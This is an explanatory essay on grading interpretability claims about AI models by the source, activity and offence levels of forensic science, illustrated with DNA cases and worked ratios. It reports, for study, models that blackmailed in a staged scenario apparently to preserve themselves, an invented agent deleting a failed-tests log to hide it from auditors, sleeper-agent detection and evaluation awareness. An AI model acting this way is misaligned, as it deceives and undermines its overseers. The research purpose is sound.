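# Feature presence and causal involvement: grading interpretability claims by the levels used in forensic science

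## What a finding about a model's internals consists of

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a model between its input and its output. AI developers now include its findings in the safety reports they publish about new models. An invented example of such a finding is "a concealment feature was active while the model edited the file". Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), a public report on the model's behavior in testing, contains a similar one. A feature labeled "strategic manipulation" became active as the model searched a filesystem for files about the scoring of its task.

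The made-up sentence could mean several things. At a minimum, it means that an analysis tool returned a higher number than usual at that point in the text. It could also mean that the model's internal state held information about concealment, which would be true if the model was hiding something, but also if the file was about hiding things. A stronger reading is that this information helped produce the edit, so the model would have done something else without it. Many readers will go further and conclude that the model knew it was concealing something and intended to.

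A feature can fire when a model is only reading about a concept or writing fiction in which a character invokes it. Anthropic ran into this when it searched for worrying episodes by flagging training transcripts in which a feature's peak activation reached the 99th percentile of a comparison set, and it had to discard whole groups of transcripts as a result. Published research has a similar problem. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reports that roughly half of 186 claims from 50 papers can be read as claiming more than their evidence supports. Forensic scientists, who face a similar risk of treating a trace as proof of an act and an act as proof of guilt, grade their statements by level.

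### Layers, positions and activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, passes these tokens through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, the model computes a list of numbers, often thousands long, called an activation. "The model's internal state" means the grid of activations across all layers and positions.

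The layers communicate through what researchers call the residual stream. Each layer takes the current vector at a position, computes two updates and adds them on:

new vector = old vector + attention update + MLP update

The attention update brings in information from other positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) update transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, a final set of weights turns the vector into a score, or logit, for each possible next token. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) unrolls this sum to show that the stream at any layer equals the input plus everything earlier components have written to it. An early layer can therefore write something that stays in the stream for the rest of the computation but that no later layer reads.

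Since an activation is a list of numbers, it is also a point in a space with one dimension per number. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond roughly to directions in this space. The further an activation lies along one of these directions, the more strongly the concept is present. A feature usually means a direction (or a small subspace) that researchers take to correspond to a concept, though Barez and colleagues list concepts that straight lines describe badly. They also define a feature more strictly, requiring the direction to be causally relevant to the concept's expression. Under their definition, calling something a "concealment feature" already claims that it has a causal effect. The usual definition leaves that open, as most findings must at first.

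### How researchers measure a behaviour

Any claim that something inside a model affected its behaviour requires a numerical measure of that behaviour. The simplest is the probability the model gives to a particular next token. Probabilities move little when they are already near 0 or 1, so researchers often use the logit difference instead, which is one token's score minus another's. If only two tokens are possible, a logit difference of d gives the first a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−d)), so differences of −2, 0 and 2 correspond to 12%, 50% and 88%. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a model that answers "True" or "False". They subtracted the logit of "False" from the logit of "True" and counted an answer as flipped when the difference changed sign.

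Editing a file or deleting a database takes many tokens, so no single logit captures it. Researchers instead let the model respond many times and count how often the action occurs. Anthropic cut real transcripts just before a destructive action, had the model continue from that point repeatedly, and measured how often the continuations contained one. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single response is not enough evidence about causes, because a model that reasons in text before answering could have reasoned in many other ways from the same prompt. They drew 100 continuations from each sentence of the reasoning they studied.

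### Five methods on a vector of two numbers

Suppose a tiny network decides whether to edit a file or leave it alone, and its activation has only two coordinates. The first is 3 if the text in front of the network concerns concealment and 0 if it does not. The second is 1 if the user asked for an edit and −1 if the user asked the network to leave the file alone. The output weights are 0 and 2, so the logit difference between "edit" and "leave" is

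0 × (first coordinate) + 2 × (second coordinate)

For a text about concealment in which the user asks for an edit, the activation is (3, 1), the logit difference is 2, and the network assigns "edit" a probability of 88%.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a concept from activations. In this example, the probe can simply report concealment whenever the first coordinate exceeds 1.5. The network has four possible activations, (3, 1), (3, −1), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the probe classifies all of them correctly. Decodability is the degree to which a probe can recover a concept, so concealment is perfectly decodable here.

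A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance; people or other models label the features afterwards, usually by looking at the texts that activate them most. For the tiny network, a dictionary might hold three directions: (1, 0) for concealment, (0, 1) for "edit requested" and (0, −1) for "leave alone requested". The SAE rewrites (3, 1) as 3 times the concealment direction plus 1 times the "edit requested" direction, so the concealment feature is active with strength 3 and the "leave alone requested" feature is at zero.

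The other methods change the activation and let the computation continue. Ablation means removing a component or direction and measuring how behaviour changes. To remove a direction w from an activation h, one subtracts the part of h that lies along w, which is (h·w/‖w‖²)w. Removing the concealment direction turns the activation (3, 1) into (0, 1).

Activation patching replaces activations in one run with those from another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains it with landmarks. A researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activation of some component, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activation substituted. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where a landmark is. Researchers can also patch a single direction. For a direction v of length 1, the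 patched activation is h + (p′ − p)v, where h is the current activation, and p and p′ are how far the activations in the current and other runs extend along v. Suppose the other run is on a harmless text whose user wants the file left alone, and its activation is (0, −1). Patching the concealment direction (1, 0) in the activation (3, 1) then gives (3, 1) + (0 − 3)(1, 0) = (0, 1).

Steering adds a multiple α of a direction v to the activation h, giving h + αv. A positive multiple strengthens the concept and a negative one inhibits it. With α = −4 along the concealment direction, the activation (3, 1) becomes (−1, 1).

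The table gives the new activation and logit difference for each intervention, with the same operation on the second coordinate for comparison.

| Change to (3, 1) | On the first coordinate (concealment) | On the second coordinate (the request) |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | (0, 1), logit difference 2 | (3, 0), logit difference 0 |
| Patching from (0, −1) | (0, 1), logit difference 2 | (3, −1), logit difference −2 |
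| Steering with α = −4 | (−1, 1), logit difference 2 | (3, −3), logit difference −6 |

Changing the concealment coordinate does not affect the output, because the output weights multiply it by zero. The network edits the file with a probability of 88% whether the coordinate is 3, 0 or −1. Yet the probe is perfect and the SAE feature is active, so a report on this network could truthfully include the sentence "a concealment feature was active while the model edited the file".

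If researchers happen to collect only the activations (3, 1) and (0, −1), concealment is present whenever the network favours editing the file and absent whenever it favours leaving the file alone. In this sample, the first coordinate predicts both concealment and the network's behaviour, even though it contributes nothing to the behaviour.

Makelov and colleagues call a direction of this kind "causally disconnected" because it distinguishes between inputs but does not affect any later component. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) restates their toy model in numbers. The network writes its input along (1, 0, 1) and reads its output along (0, 2, 1), so an input of x becomes the activation (x, 0, x), and the output is x. The first and third coordinates both carry the input perfectly. Deleting the first leaves the output at x, while deleting the third reduces it to 0. The network depends on the information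 but uses only one of the two copies. Finding no effect from an intervention at one location therefore can't show by itself that the network doesn't use the concept at all.

### The same gap in trained models

The same gap appears in trained models, though less cleanly. Tiwari and colleagues gave factual statements to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, with an instruction to answer deceptively. They took an existing truth probe and ranked SAE features twice, once by how closely each one aligns with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's True/False logit difference is to it. The top 100 features on each list had only 12 in common. They then ablated features and counted how many answers flipped. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%,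 and removing random features flipped 1%. However, removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's own score about five times as much as removing the shared features did.

This result is less clear-cut than the one from the toy network. Six percent is more than the figure for the random features, and when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the data and ablated them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. They also started from a probe direction that does affect behaviour when one intervenes on the whole direction. So in a real model, "unused" will often be a matter of degree.

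Probes can also miss activations that affect a model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on vision transformers that count objects in images. In the middle layers, patching the positions that cover the objects flips the model's answer, although probes recover little about the count there. In the final layer, a probe can read the count from those positions, but patching them no longer changes the answer. Someone who relied on probes alone to find where these positions affect the answer would have picked the wrong layer.

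### Decisions that depend on the difference

A developer who sees the concealment finding might consider retraining the model. If the feature helps to produce the bad edits, training that weakens it may reduce them. In the tiny network, training that pushed the first coordinate to zero would stop the probe from firing but leave every edit as likely as before. That would be worse than doing nothing, because the developer would lose the warning. Anthropic states that it sometimes fixed training problems that its feature monitoring had revealed, but never used the feature activations as a training signal.

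A monitor only has to raise an alarm at the right times, so it can rely on a direction that has no effect on the behaviour, as long as the two stay correlated. Barez and colleagues make this point with "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to switch to a harmful behaviour when a trigger appears in the prompt. Simple probes separated triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly, scoring above 99% where 50% is chance, though nobody had shown that the probed direction drives the behaviour. The developer needs to know whether the correlation will hold on inputs unlike those in the test.

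Deciding how far to trust a safety test is harder when the model may have recognised it as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses the system card for the later Claude Mythos 5.2, in which a judge uses internal readouts to score each transcript from 1 to 10. Scores of 2 to 5 cover weak evidence and states that are present but unconnected to anything the model does. A score of 6 or higher means that the readouts connect the state to a concrete choice. For awareness of being tested, 43% of the audit transcripts scored 6 or higher. The scale separates presence from influence, but cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell how much to discount the test results.

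The most serious conclusion is that a model misbehaved on purpose. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic writes that its interpretability analyses indicate that the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive" while it carries out reckless or destructive actions. Such wording invites blame and can change what a developer does next, because a model that knowingly breaks rules may be unsafe to deploy at all, while one that blunders may need better instructions. Macar and colleagues give a reason to be careful, although they studied written reasoning and not activations. In their staged scenario, models blackmailed someone, apparently to preserve themselves, and their reasoning contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". When the researchers resampled the reasoning until such content stayed out of it altogether,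 the models' final decisions hardly changed, so the stated motive seems to have had very little effect. Sentences that laid out a plan affected the decisions more.

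## How forensic science separates source, activity and offence

Inferring a deliberate act of concealment from an active concealment feature takes several steps, and criminal courts face similar ones. Suppose police find a suspect's DNA on the handle of a knife that killed a man. The suspect may never have touched the knife, because someone else's hands can transfer DNA. If he did touch it, he may only have sliced bread with it. If he stabbed the man, he may have been defending himself.

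In 1998 Cook, Evett, Jackson, Jones and Lambert published the hierarchy of propositions, a scheme for separating the questions forensic scientists address. It came out of a project at Britain's Forensic Science Service. A proposition is a statement about what happened, and forensic scientists always weigh it against a stated alternative. The scheme originally had three levels. Source-level propositions concern where a trace came from, activity-level propositions concern what somebody did, and offence-level propositions concern whether somebody committed a crime.

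DNA analysis soon needed a fourth level. Laboratories used to work mostly with visible stains, so when they identified whose DNA was in a bloodstain, they could usually assume the blood was that person's too. Newer methods can produce a profile from a few invisible cells, so a laboratory may know whose DNA it has without knowing whether it came from blood, saliva or skin. *Interpreting small quantities of DNA* (2002) introduced the sub-source level, which covers only whose DNA it is. According to the paper, disputes were by then already shifting to how the DNA had got there.

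The table applies all four levels to an invented case. The knife handle has a faint reddish smear and carries DNA that matches the suspect. The suspect says he was elsewhere but had shaken hands with the attacker earlier that evening.

| Level | Proposition | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-source | The DNA on the handle came from the suspect. | The DNA came from an unknown, unrelated person. |
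| Source | The blood on the handle came from the suspect. | The blood came from someone else. |
| Activity | The suspect stabbed the victim with the knife. | Another man stabbed the victim after shaking hands with the suspect. |
| Offence | The suspect murdered the victim. | The suspect did not murder the victim. |

The scheme also applies to other traces, such as glass. In the University of Dundee's *Hierarchy of propositions*, one source-level proposition is that glass on a defendant's clothing came from a smashed window, and the alternative is that it came from somewhere else.

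### The likelihood ratio

Forensic scientists measure how strongly a finding supports a proposition with a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the finding if the proposition is true / probability of the finding if the alternative is true

A ratio above 1 supports the proposition, a ratio below 1 supports the alternative, and a ratio of 1 supports neither.

All the numbers in the knife example are invented. At the sub-source level, if the DNA came from the suspect, the laboratory would almost certainly get a match, so the numerator of the likelihood ratio is about 1. If the DNA came from an unrelated person, the probability of a coincidental match would be, say, one in a billion, which makes the likelihood ratio about a billion.

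At the activity level, the finding is that DNA matching the suspect was found on the knife handle. Suppose the probability of this finding is 0.6 if he used the knife, since people don't always leave enough DNA on what they grip. Suppose it is 0.2 if he only shook hands with the person who used the knife, since that person's palm may have transferred some of his DNA to the handle. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.2 = 3.

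Multiplying the ratio of 3 by the odds from the rest of the evidence gives the odds with the DNA included. If the other evidence puts the odds that the suspect, rather than the other man, was the attacker at 1 to 4 (a probability of 20%), the DNA raises them to 3 to 4 (43%). Someone who multiplied by the billion instead would get odds of 250 million to 1.

The 0.2 is the probability of finding the DNA if the handshake story is true, whereas the probability that the story is true, given the DNA evidence, is still 57%. Mistaking the first probability for the second is known as the prosecutor's fallacy, or transposing the conditional. To avoid it, Gill, Hicks and colleagues (2020), in *DNA commission of the International society for forensic genetics*, tell scientists to give opinions only on their results and never on the propositions, whatever the level.

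### Why a value at one level does not carry to the next

Gill and colleagues also state that carrying a likelihood ratio from a low level to a higher one is not valid. In the knife example, the billion came from the rarity of the DNA profile, which matters only if the DNA might belong to a stranger who happens to match. On the handshake account, the DNA is the suspect's own. The chance of a coincidental match raises the denominator from 0.2 to 0.2000000008 at most, so the ratio stays at 3. A DNA test with a coincidence rate of one in a trillion would also leave it at 3.

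Changing the alternative can greatly change the ratio. Suppose the suspect says he has never met the attacker or been near the knife. If this is true and nothing went wrong in the investigation, only a coincidence could explain the match, and the ratio is about 0.6 divided by one in a billion, or 600 million. But errors do happen, and if there is one chance in 10,000 that someone contaminated the sample with the suspect's DNA, the ratio drops to about 6,000.

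An Australian court convicted Farah Jama of rape when the only incriminating evidence was a DNA profile from a swab taken from the complainant. An investigation later found that the swab had picked up his DNA through contamination in the hospital's examination room (Kennedy and Champod, 2026, *Current state*). The DNA was Jama's, so the sub-source conclusion was correct.

Meakin, Kokshoorn and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Forensic DNA evidence*, name two versions of the mistake. The source level fallacy is to treat a sub-source value as if it applied to the blood or other material. This may be harmless when a pool of blood beside a body yields a single DNA profile, but it is risky with a faint smear, because the blood may have degraded until it yields no DNA and the clear profile may come from the skin cells of someone who touched the spot later. The activity level fallacy is to treat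 a sub-source or source value as if it applied to what somebody did.

Sub-source ratios commonly reach the billions, whereas the activity-level ratios that Meakin and colleagues collected from published studies range from about 0.1 to 287.5. The largest came from a study of cable ties, where the question was whether a person had tied the victim's wrists or had only handled the tie before the robbery. Kennedy and Champod cite higher ratios, of about 800 and 1,300, from two more recent evaluations of American cases.

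Moving up a level can also make evidence stronger, because more observations become relevant. In *Case Assessment and Interpretation of Expert Evidence*, Jackson, Aitken and Roberts imagine a case in which someone stamped on a victim's head. DNA in the blood on a suspect's shoe gives a likelihood ratio of 1,000 for the blood being the victim's, and a sole mark on the victim's face gives a ratio of 50 for that shoe having made it. If the two findings are independent, their combined ratio is 50,000. The pattern of the bloodstains, which hardly matters for identifying whose blood it is, becomes relevant when the question is whether the wearer stamped on the victim. A scientist might put the probability of such a pattern at 0.75 if this shoe did the stamping and 0.002 if another did, a ratio of 375. Multiplying all three ratios gives almost 19 million. If the suspect then says that he tripped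 and accidentally kicked the head once, the victim's blood would be on his shoe either way, and the ratio could fall sharply.

### What an activity-level evaluation needs

To assign numbers like the 0.6 and 0.2 in the knife example, a scientist has to know how traces behave, which the field describes under four headings: transfer, persistence, prevalence and recovery. Transfer is the movement of material onto a surface, directly or through another person or object. Persistence is how long the material stays there. Prevalence is how often such material is present on such surfaces for reasons unrelated to the case. Recovery is the laboratory's chance of collecting and detecting the material, which depends on where the examiner swabs and how sensitive the test is.

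Intuitions about DNA transfer are sometimes wrong. In studies that Meakin and colleagues review, the length of a handshake, from 1 to 60 seconds, had very little effect on how much DNA researchers recovered from the other person's palm. People differ widely in how much DNA they leave behind. The last person to handle an object isn't always the main contributor to the DNA sample, and a person who stabs with a knife occasionally leaves no detectable DNA on it.

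Glass is easier to work with. In *Evaluation of Forensic DNA Traces When Propositions of Interest Relate to Activities*, Biedermann, Champod and colleagues (2016) consider a man who had more than 80 matching glass fragments on his sweater when police arrested him two minutes after a window was broken. In one set of experiments, people who broke windows had between 44 and 241 fragments on them. Surveys of people who had not broken windows generally found between 0 and 2 fragments of one kind on a sweater. The experimental results vary by a factor of five, but 80 fragments is still far more probable if the man broke the window. The scientist needs both sets of data to make this comparison, and Biedermann and colleagues note that most DNA studies have examined only one activity.

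Scientists must also avoid building the finding into the propositions. Suppose the two propositions are "his DNA transferred to the handle while he stabbed the victim" and "his DNA transferred to the handle while he cut bread". Both already include the transfer, so if the laboratory always recovers DNA that is there, the probability of finding it is 1 under each proposition and the ratio is 1, whichever is true. Gill and colleagues therefore advise scientists to leave the word "transfer" out of propositions and describe only what people did.

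In the trial of Amanda Knox, whom Italian prosecutors accused of a stabbing, the court likewise had to consider whether her DNA was on a knife handle because she had stabbed someone or because she had cut food. The knife came from her boyfriend's flat, where she regularly cooked. The first court reasoned that stabbing was the more likely explanation, but a later court reversed the decision. Gill and colleagues point out that both activities would leave indistinguishable DNA on the handle. Other observations, such as the absence of bloodstains and the clean starch grains on the blade, could have helped.

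### One particle in a coat pocket

On 26 April 1999, someone shot the British television presenter Jill Dando dead outside her home in London. Almost a year later, police searched Barry George's flat and took away a coat. The forensic scientist Robin Keeley found a single particle of firearm discharge residue, about a hundredth of a millimetre across, in an inside pocket. It contained the same elements as residue from the cartridge case and from Dando's hair. A jury convicted George of murder in July 2001 by a majority of ten to one, and his first appeal failed.

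Much of the argument at the trial concerned whether the particle could have reached the pocket innocently, for instance through contact with armed police. Keeley considered each occasion the defence proposed and called contamination "most unlikely" every time. The prosecution told the jury that the particle was "compelling evidence of his guilt". But the Court of Appeal's *George v R* (2007) records that nobody asked Keeley how likely it was that a gunman's pocket would contain such a particle a year after the shooting, so the jury had heard only about the denominator of the likelihood ratio, the probability of finding the particle if the defendant was not the gunman.

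After the trial, Ian Evett, one of the scientists behind the hierarchy, asked Keeley to consider the finding under both propositions. Keeley estimated the probability of finding one or a few particles at 1 in 100 if George had shot Dando, and also at 1 in 100 if he had not. The ratio was 1, and Keeley agreed that the finding was neutral. By the same estimates, the search was unlikely to help either side, because the probability of finding no particles in the pocket was 99 in 100 under either proposition. Evett called the figures rough and said that only their relative size mattered.

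The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2007 because the trial evidence had misled the jury. Jackson and colleagues report that the judge at the retrial refused to admit the particle and the jury acquitted George. They describe the trial evidence as mostly source-level, since it dealt with whether the particle came from the murder weapon, and the jury may have treated it as evidence of who fired the gun. They add that a particle like this could still be relevant against someone who claims never to have fired a gun, because the propositions would be different.

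The appeal judges made a smaller mistake when they wrote that there was "an even chance" that the particle came from innocent contamination. A likelihood ratio of 1 does not change the odds set by the other evidence, so the chance was even only if that evidence had already made it even.

### Why the offence level belongs to the court

Offence-level propositions depend on intent and legal definitions as well as on what someone physically did. The University of Dundee's *Activity level propositions* gives the example of a defendant kicking someone. Even if the kick happened, it may have been lawful, so the court has to decide whether it was assault. Jackson and colleagues argue that tying someone's wrists becomes "robbery" only through a further step of legal classification.

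DNA evidence usually can't help with that step. Suppose everyone agrees that the suspect in the knife example stabbed the victim, and the only dispute is whether it was murder or self-defence. He would have gripped the handle either way, so the probability of finding his DNA is 0.6 on both accounts and the likelihood ratio is 1. The court has to rely on other evidence, such as threats he made beforehand or what witnesses saw. A pathologist might help establish whether the victim struck first, but that is another activity-level question.

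### Should scientists report on activities when data are thin?

Many forensic scientists would rather report only on the source of a trace. Kennedy and Champod know of no accredited American laboratory that issues formal reports on DNA at the activity level, although laboratories in several other countries do. The Netherlands Forensic Institute began issuing them in 2013 and had completed 65 by 2023. In December 2025 the Scientific Working Group on DNA Analysis Methods (SWGDAM), an influential group of scientists from American DNA laboratories, approved its *Position Statement on Formal Activity Level Reporting (ALR)*, which calls the practice in its present form unsuitable for American criminal courts.

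One reason is the lack of data. According to SWGDAM, published experiments rarely replicate real casework and differ too much in design for laboratories to combine them easily. A speaker quoted in SWGDAM's *July 2025 Semi-Annual Meeting Report* (2025) compared adopting the method now to "building the plane while trying to fly it". A review panel also found, in a report published by NIST, the US standards institute, that research is lacking for many of the conclusions scientists might want to draw.

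Biedermann and colleagues reply that scientists can reason from related data. For example, touching a surface with bare hands seldom leaves more than about 200 nanograms of DNA, so finding more than that after indirect transfer should be less probable still, even if nobody has run the exact experiment. They also recommend varying the uncertain inputs to see how much the answer changes. That is good advice, but it can show how little a scientist knows. If the 0.2 in the knife example could be anything from 0.05 to 0.5, the ratio could be anything from 12 to 1.2, and a report that gave only the 3 would be misleading.

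Personal experience is a doubtful substitute for data, because scientists rarely learn what happened in past cases. In *R v Weller* (2010), English appeal judges nevertheless preferred a prosecution scientist's casework experience to the experimental data that the defence relied on. Meakin and colleagues report that most of the scientific response was critical. Under 2026 guidance from the Forensic Science Regulator for England and Wales, summarised by Kennedy and Champod, experts should preferably give a number where the data are robust, and may give a range or order of magnitude where data are limited. Where they have only experience, they may use words, provided they disclose that they are relying on experience.

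A second complaint is that every case is different, and no experiment reproduces the exact grip, surface and delay before the police arrived. Biedermann and colleagues answer that doctors also rely on trials with other patients. A scientist needs to model only the details that change the result, and can average over the unknown ones. This seems right for the physical details, but it helps less with the ratio's dependence on the defendant's story, which the defence in an American trial may withhold or change at any time.

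Hunt (2025), in *Activity Level Testimony in U.S. Courts*, turns this into a legal objection. Hunt, a policy adviser at the FBI Laboratory writing in a personal capacity, argues that a prosecution expert can't just assume an innocent explanation. The prosecution must offer evidence for the facts its expert assumes, and it will seldom have any for the defence's version. If the defence objects, the judge should exclude the alternative proposition and, with it, the likelihood ratio. Jackson and colleagues would say that an alternative always exists logically, since denying the prosecution's claim is enough to state one. But "he did not stab the victim" covers both a man who shook the attacker's hand and a man who was never in the city, and the probability of the DNA findings is very different in those two cases. Hunt's argument is about what American courts may admit. If the judge excludes the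 ratio of 3, the jury will still hear the ratio of a billion, and Hunt's argument gives no reason to think that the larger ratio answers the question of who held the knife.

Some lawyers also worry that an expert who evaluates "he stabbed the victim" seems to be doing the jury's job. Gill and colleagues and Biedermann and colleagues both answer that the expert gives only the probability of the findings on each account and leaves the court to decide which account is true. The distinction is sound but hard to maintain in a courtroom, probably most of all when an expert has prepared no evaluation and a lawyer asks how the DNA got there. In a survey of 54 American respondents that Kennedy and Champod cite, 53% said they would answer such a question in general terms, often by saying that one scenario was more probable than another, which the rules prohibit. Another 45% said they would decline.

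## The same levels applied to claims about AI models

When a feature fires, interpretability researchers have to ask why it fired and whether it had anything to do with what the model did. Lawyers ask DNA experts similar questions. Interpretability has no agreed levels for grading the answers, but the forensic levels carry over reasonably well. The proposed adaptation has four kinds of statement: readings, presence claims, involvement claims and conduct claims.

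In an invented case, a company has an AI agent tidy up a software project. One file is a log of failed safety tests, and an employee has written "keep this away from the auditors" at the top. The agent deletes the log. Just before it writes the delete command, an SAE feature that researchers have labelled "concealment" fires.

### Four kinds of claim

A reading is the raw output of an interpretability tool, such as a value of 8.2 for the concealment feature at the last token before the command. Someone may have logged the wrong token or feature, but anyone with access to the model can check by rerunning the same text, so readings seldom cause disputes.

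A presence claim is that the reading reflects information about the named concept rather than something that tends to accompany it. According to the University of Dundee's *Source level propositions*, source-level propositions do not address how or why a trace came to be where it was. Presence claims likewise do not address how or why the information came to be where it is. An involvement claim is that the information helped produce a behaviour, on average or in one episode. A conduct claim is that the model knew, intended, deceived or concealed.

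| Claim | Forensic level | Proposition | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Sub-source | The feature's value just before the command was 8.2. | The value was near zero, and the logged number is a mistake. |
| Presence | Source | The activation held information about concealment. | The feature fired on something else, such as talk of deleting files. |
| Involvement | Activity | Information about concealment helped produce the deletion. | The model was only processing text about concealment and would have deleted the log anyway. |
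| Conduct | Offence | The model deleted the log in order to hide the failed tests. | The information led to the deletion, but the model had no such aim. |

Each alternative accepts the claim in the row above it and disputes only the next step. The alternatives are plausible. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) warns that role-play, villainous characters or high-stakes vocabulary can trigger a deception probe when there is no deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that even a feature that fires whenever a model deceives might be only a by-product of the deception.

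Suppose, as an alternative to the conduct claim, that the company had told the agent to remove all confidential files before publishing the project. The employee's note marks the log as confidential, so information about concealment does lead to the deletion, but the agent is doing the clean-up it was told to do. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes the general point that an experiment may find a causal mechanism for deception without establishing where the objective behind it came from. The objective could have come from training, the prompt or the software around the model.

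### Working out the ratios

The numbers for this case are invented too. Suppose the concealment feature fires on 95% of texts that concern concealment and 1% of texts that don't. For the presence claim, the likelihood ratio is

0.95 / 0.01 = 95

However, the 1% is an average over all sorts of text, and the agent was deleting files. If the feature fires on 40% of texts about deleting files but not concealment, the ratio against that more specific alternative is 0.95/0.4, or about 2.4.

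High accuracy does not rule out such a correlate, as Klein (2026) demonstrates in *Decodability Is Not Validity*. In a version of the demonstration adapted to this case, a score is 1 if a text concerns concealment and 0 if not, plus 0.5 if it concerns deleting files. Texts about concealment then score 1 or 1.5 and all others score 0 or 0.5, so the score separates the two groups perfectly even though it also depends on deletion.

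Trained probes behave similarly. Klein trained probes to detect whether restaurant reviewers liked the service, using reviews in which opinions of the food and the service agreed 90% of the time. Among probes that were about equally accurate on Qwen2.5-7B, rewriting only the food comments shifted the service score by 54% to 83% of the average gap between scores for good and bad service. When food and service opinions were uncorrelated in the training reviews, the shift for the most accurate probes was 2% to 28%. Klein advises anyone who claims that a direction measures a concept to name the plausible correlates and test for each one.

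For the involvement claim, the rival account is that the model was only processing text about concealment. On that account the employee's note is still in front of the model, so the feature should usually fire anyway. Suppose it does so with probability 0.8, a little less than 0.95 because the feature may respond more weakly to a note that plays no part in what the model does next. The ratio is

0.95 / 0.8 ≈ 1.2

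If the other evidence puts the odds that concealment helped produce the deletion at 1 to 4 (20%), the firing raises them to about 1.2 to 4 (23%). Multiplying by 95 instead would give 95 to 4 (96%).

Cutting the feature's false alarms from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 would raise the presence ratio to 9,500 but leave the involvement ratio at 1.2, because the text concerned concealment under both accounts of the deletion. The involvement ratio would be about 2.4 if the alternative were that the agent was clearing out old files and had read nothing about concealment, because the feature fires on 40% of such texts anyway. But anyone who opens the log can see the note and reject that account without an SAE.

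Raising the involvement ratio requires another kind of finding. Suppose researchers restart the agent 100 times from just before the deletion, and another 100 times with the feature ablated, and the number of deletions falls from 90 to 30. Suppose also that the probability of such a drop is 0.7 if concealment was helping to produce the deletion and 0.05 if it was not, since ablation can disrupt a model in unrelated ways. The ratio is then 14. If the two findings are independent, their combined ratio is about 17, which raises the odds from 1:4 to about 17:4 (81%).

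The same experiment does not support the conduct claim if the alternative explanation is that the agent was removing confidential files as instructed. An obedient agent would also delete the log less often after the ablation, because without the information about concealment it could not tell that the log was confidential. If the drop in deletions has a probability of 0.7 under both explanations, the likelihood ratio is 1. Reading the company's instructions to the agent would be more useful than another ablation.

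### Pearl's ladder

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts claims using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. Its rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual, and evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. The paper's worked example is refusal, in which a model declines to answer a harmful request. A "jailbreak" is a prompt that gets the model to comply anyway.

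| Rung | Question | An answer supports | It does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go together with refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer. | The model represents or computes refusal here. |
| Intervention | Does replacing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions. | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect holds for new jailbreaks. |
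| Counterfactual | For one prompt that jailbroke the model, what change would have made it refuse? | The change would have caused refusal in this run. | The same change would work on other prompts. |

Let y be whether the model refuses and h the activation. An association means that p(y | h) differs from p(y). An intervention concerns p(y | do(h := h′)), where "do" means that the researcher sets the activation to h′ and lets the rest of the computation run. Suppose a model refuses 50% of prompts overall but 90% of those that produce a certain activation. If researchers force that activation on every prompt and the model still refuses 50%, the association was real, but the activation does not affect the overall refusal rate. Joshi and colleagues note that an earlier layer may hold another concept that influences both the activation and the refusal.

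The ladder overlaps with the four kinds of claim. Readings are associations, and involvement claims need at least an intervention. The ladder is better at separating an average effect from an effect in one run, which is a counterfactual matter. But the rung of a method doesn't determine the level of the claim it supports. Klein tested what a probe score measures by editing the reviews, which is an intervention on the input, yet the result bears only on presence. Conversely, an effect on behaviour doesn't establish what the information was about. Adding a vector to the activations may reliably change how often a model refuses, but Joshi and colleagues caution that the vector may still mix several concepts.

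Pearl's ladder classifies questions by kind, whereas the forensic levels also classify them by who can answer them. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for England and Wales, leaves it to the court to decide whether every element of an offence has been proved. Below that level, it encourages experts to give opinions on activities when they have enough information about the case. The ladder has no rung for the conduct claim about the deleted log. Even if a counterfactual answer established that the agent would have kept the log without the information about concealment, people could still disagree about whether it meant to hide anything.

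The forensic levels also require the scientist to state a rival explanation. A researcher can honestly report that the concealment feature is associated with deletions without considering that the feature may respond to talk of deleting files. Having to write down an alternative explanation for a presence claim makes this possibility harder to overlook.

### Where the analogy strains

A crime happens once, but researchers who have a model's weights can rerun the model on the same text, with or without changes. They can therefore produce more data, the shortage of which makes many forensic scientists unwilling to report on activities. Instead of guessing the 0.8 in the example, they could collect texts that mention concealment, keep those where cutting the mention leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, and count how often the feature fires on them. These experiments also have weaknesses.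 Editing an activation can put the model in a state that no ordinary text would produce, and a rerun is a different run from the one in which the agent deleted the log.

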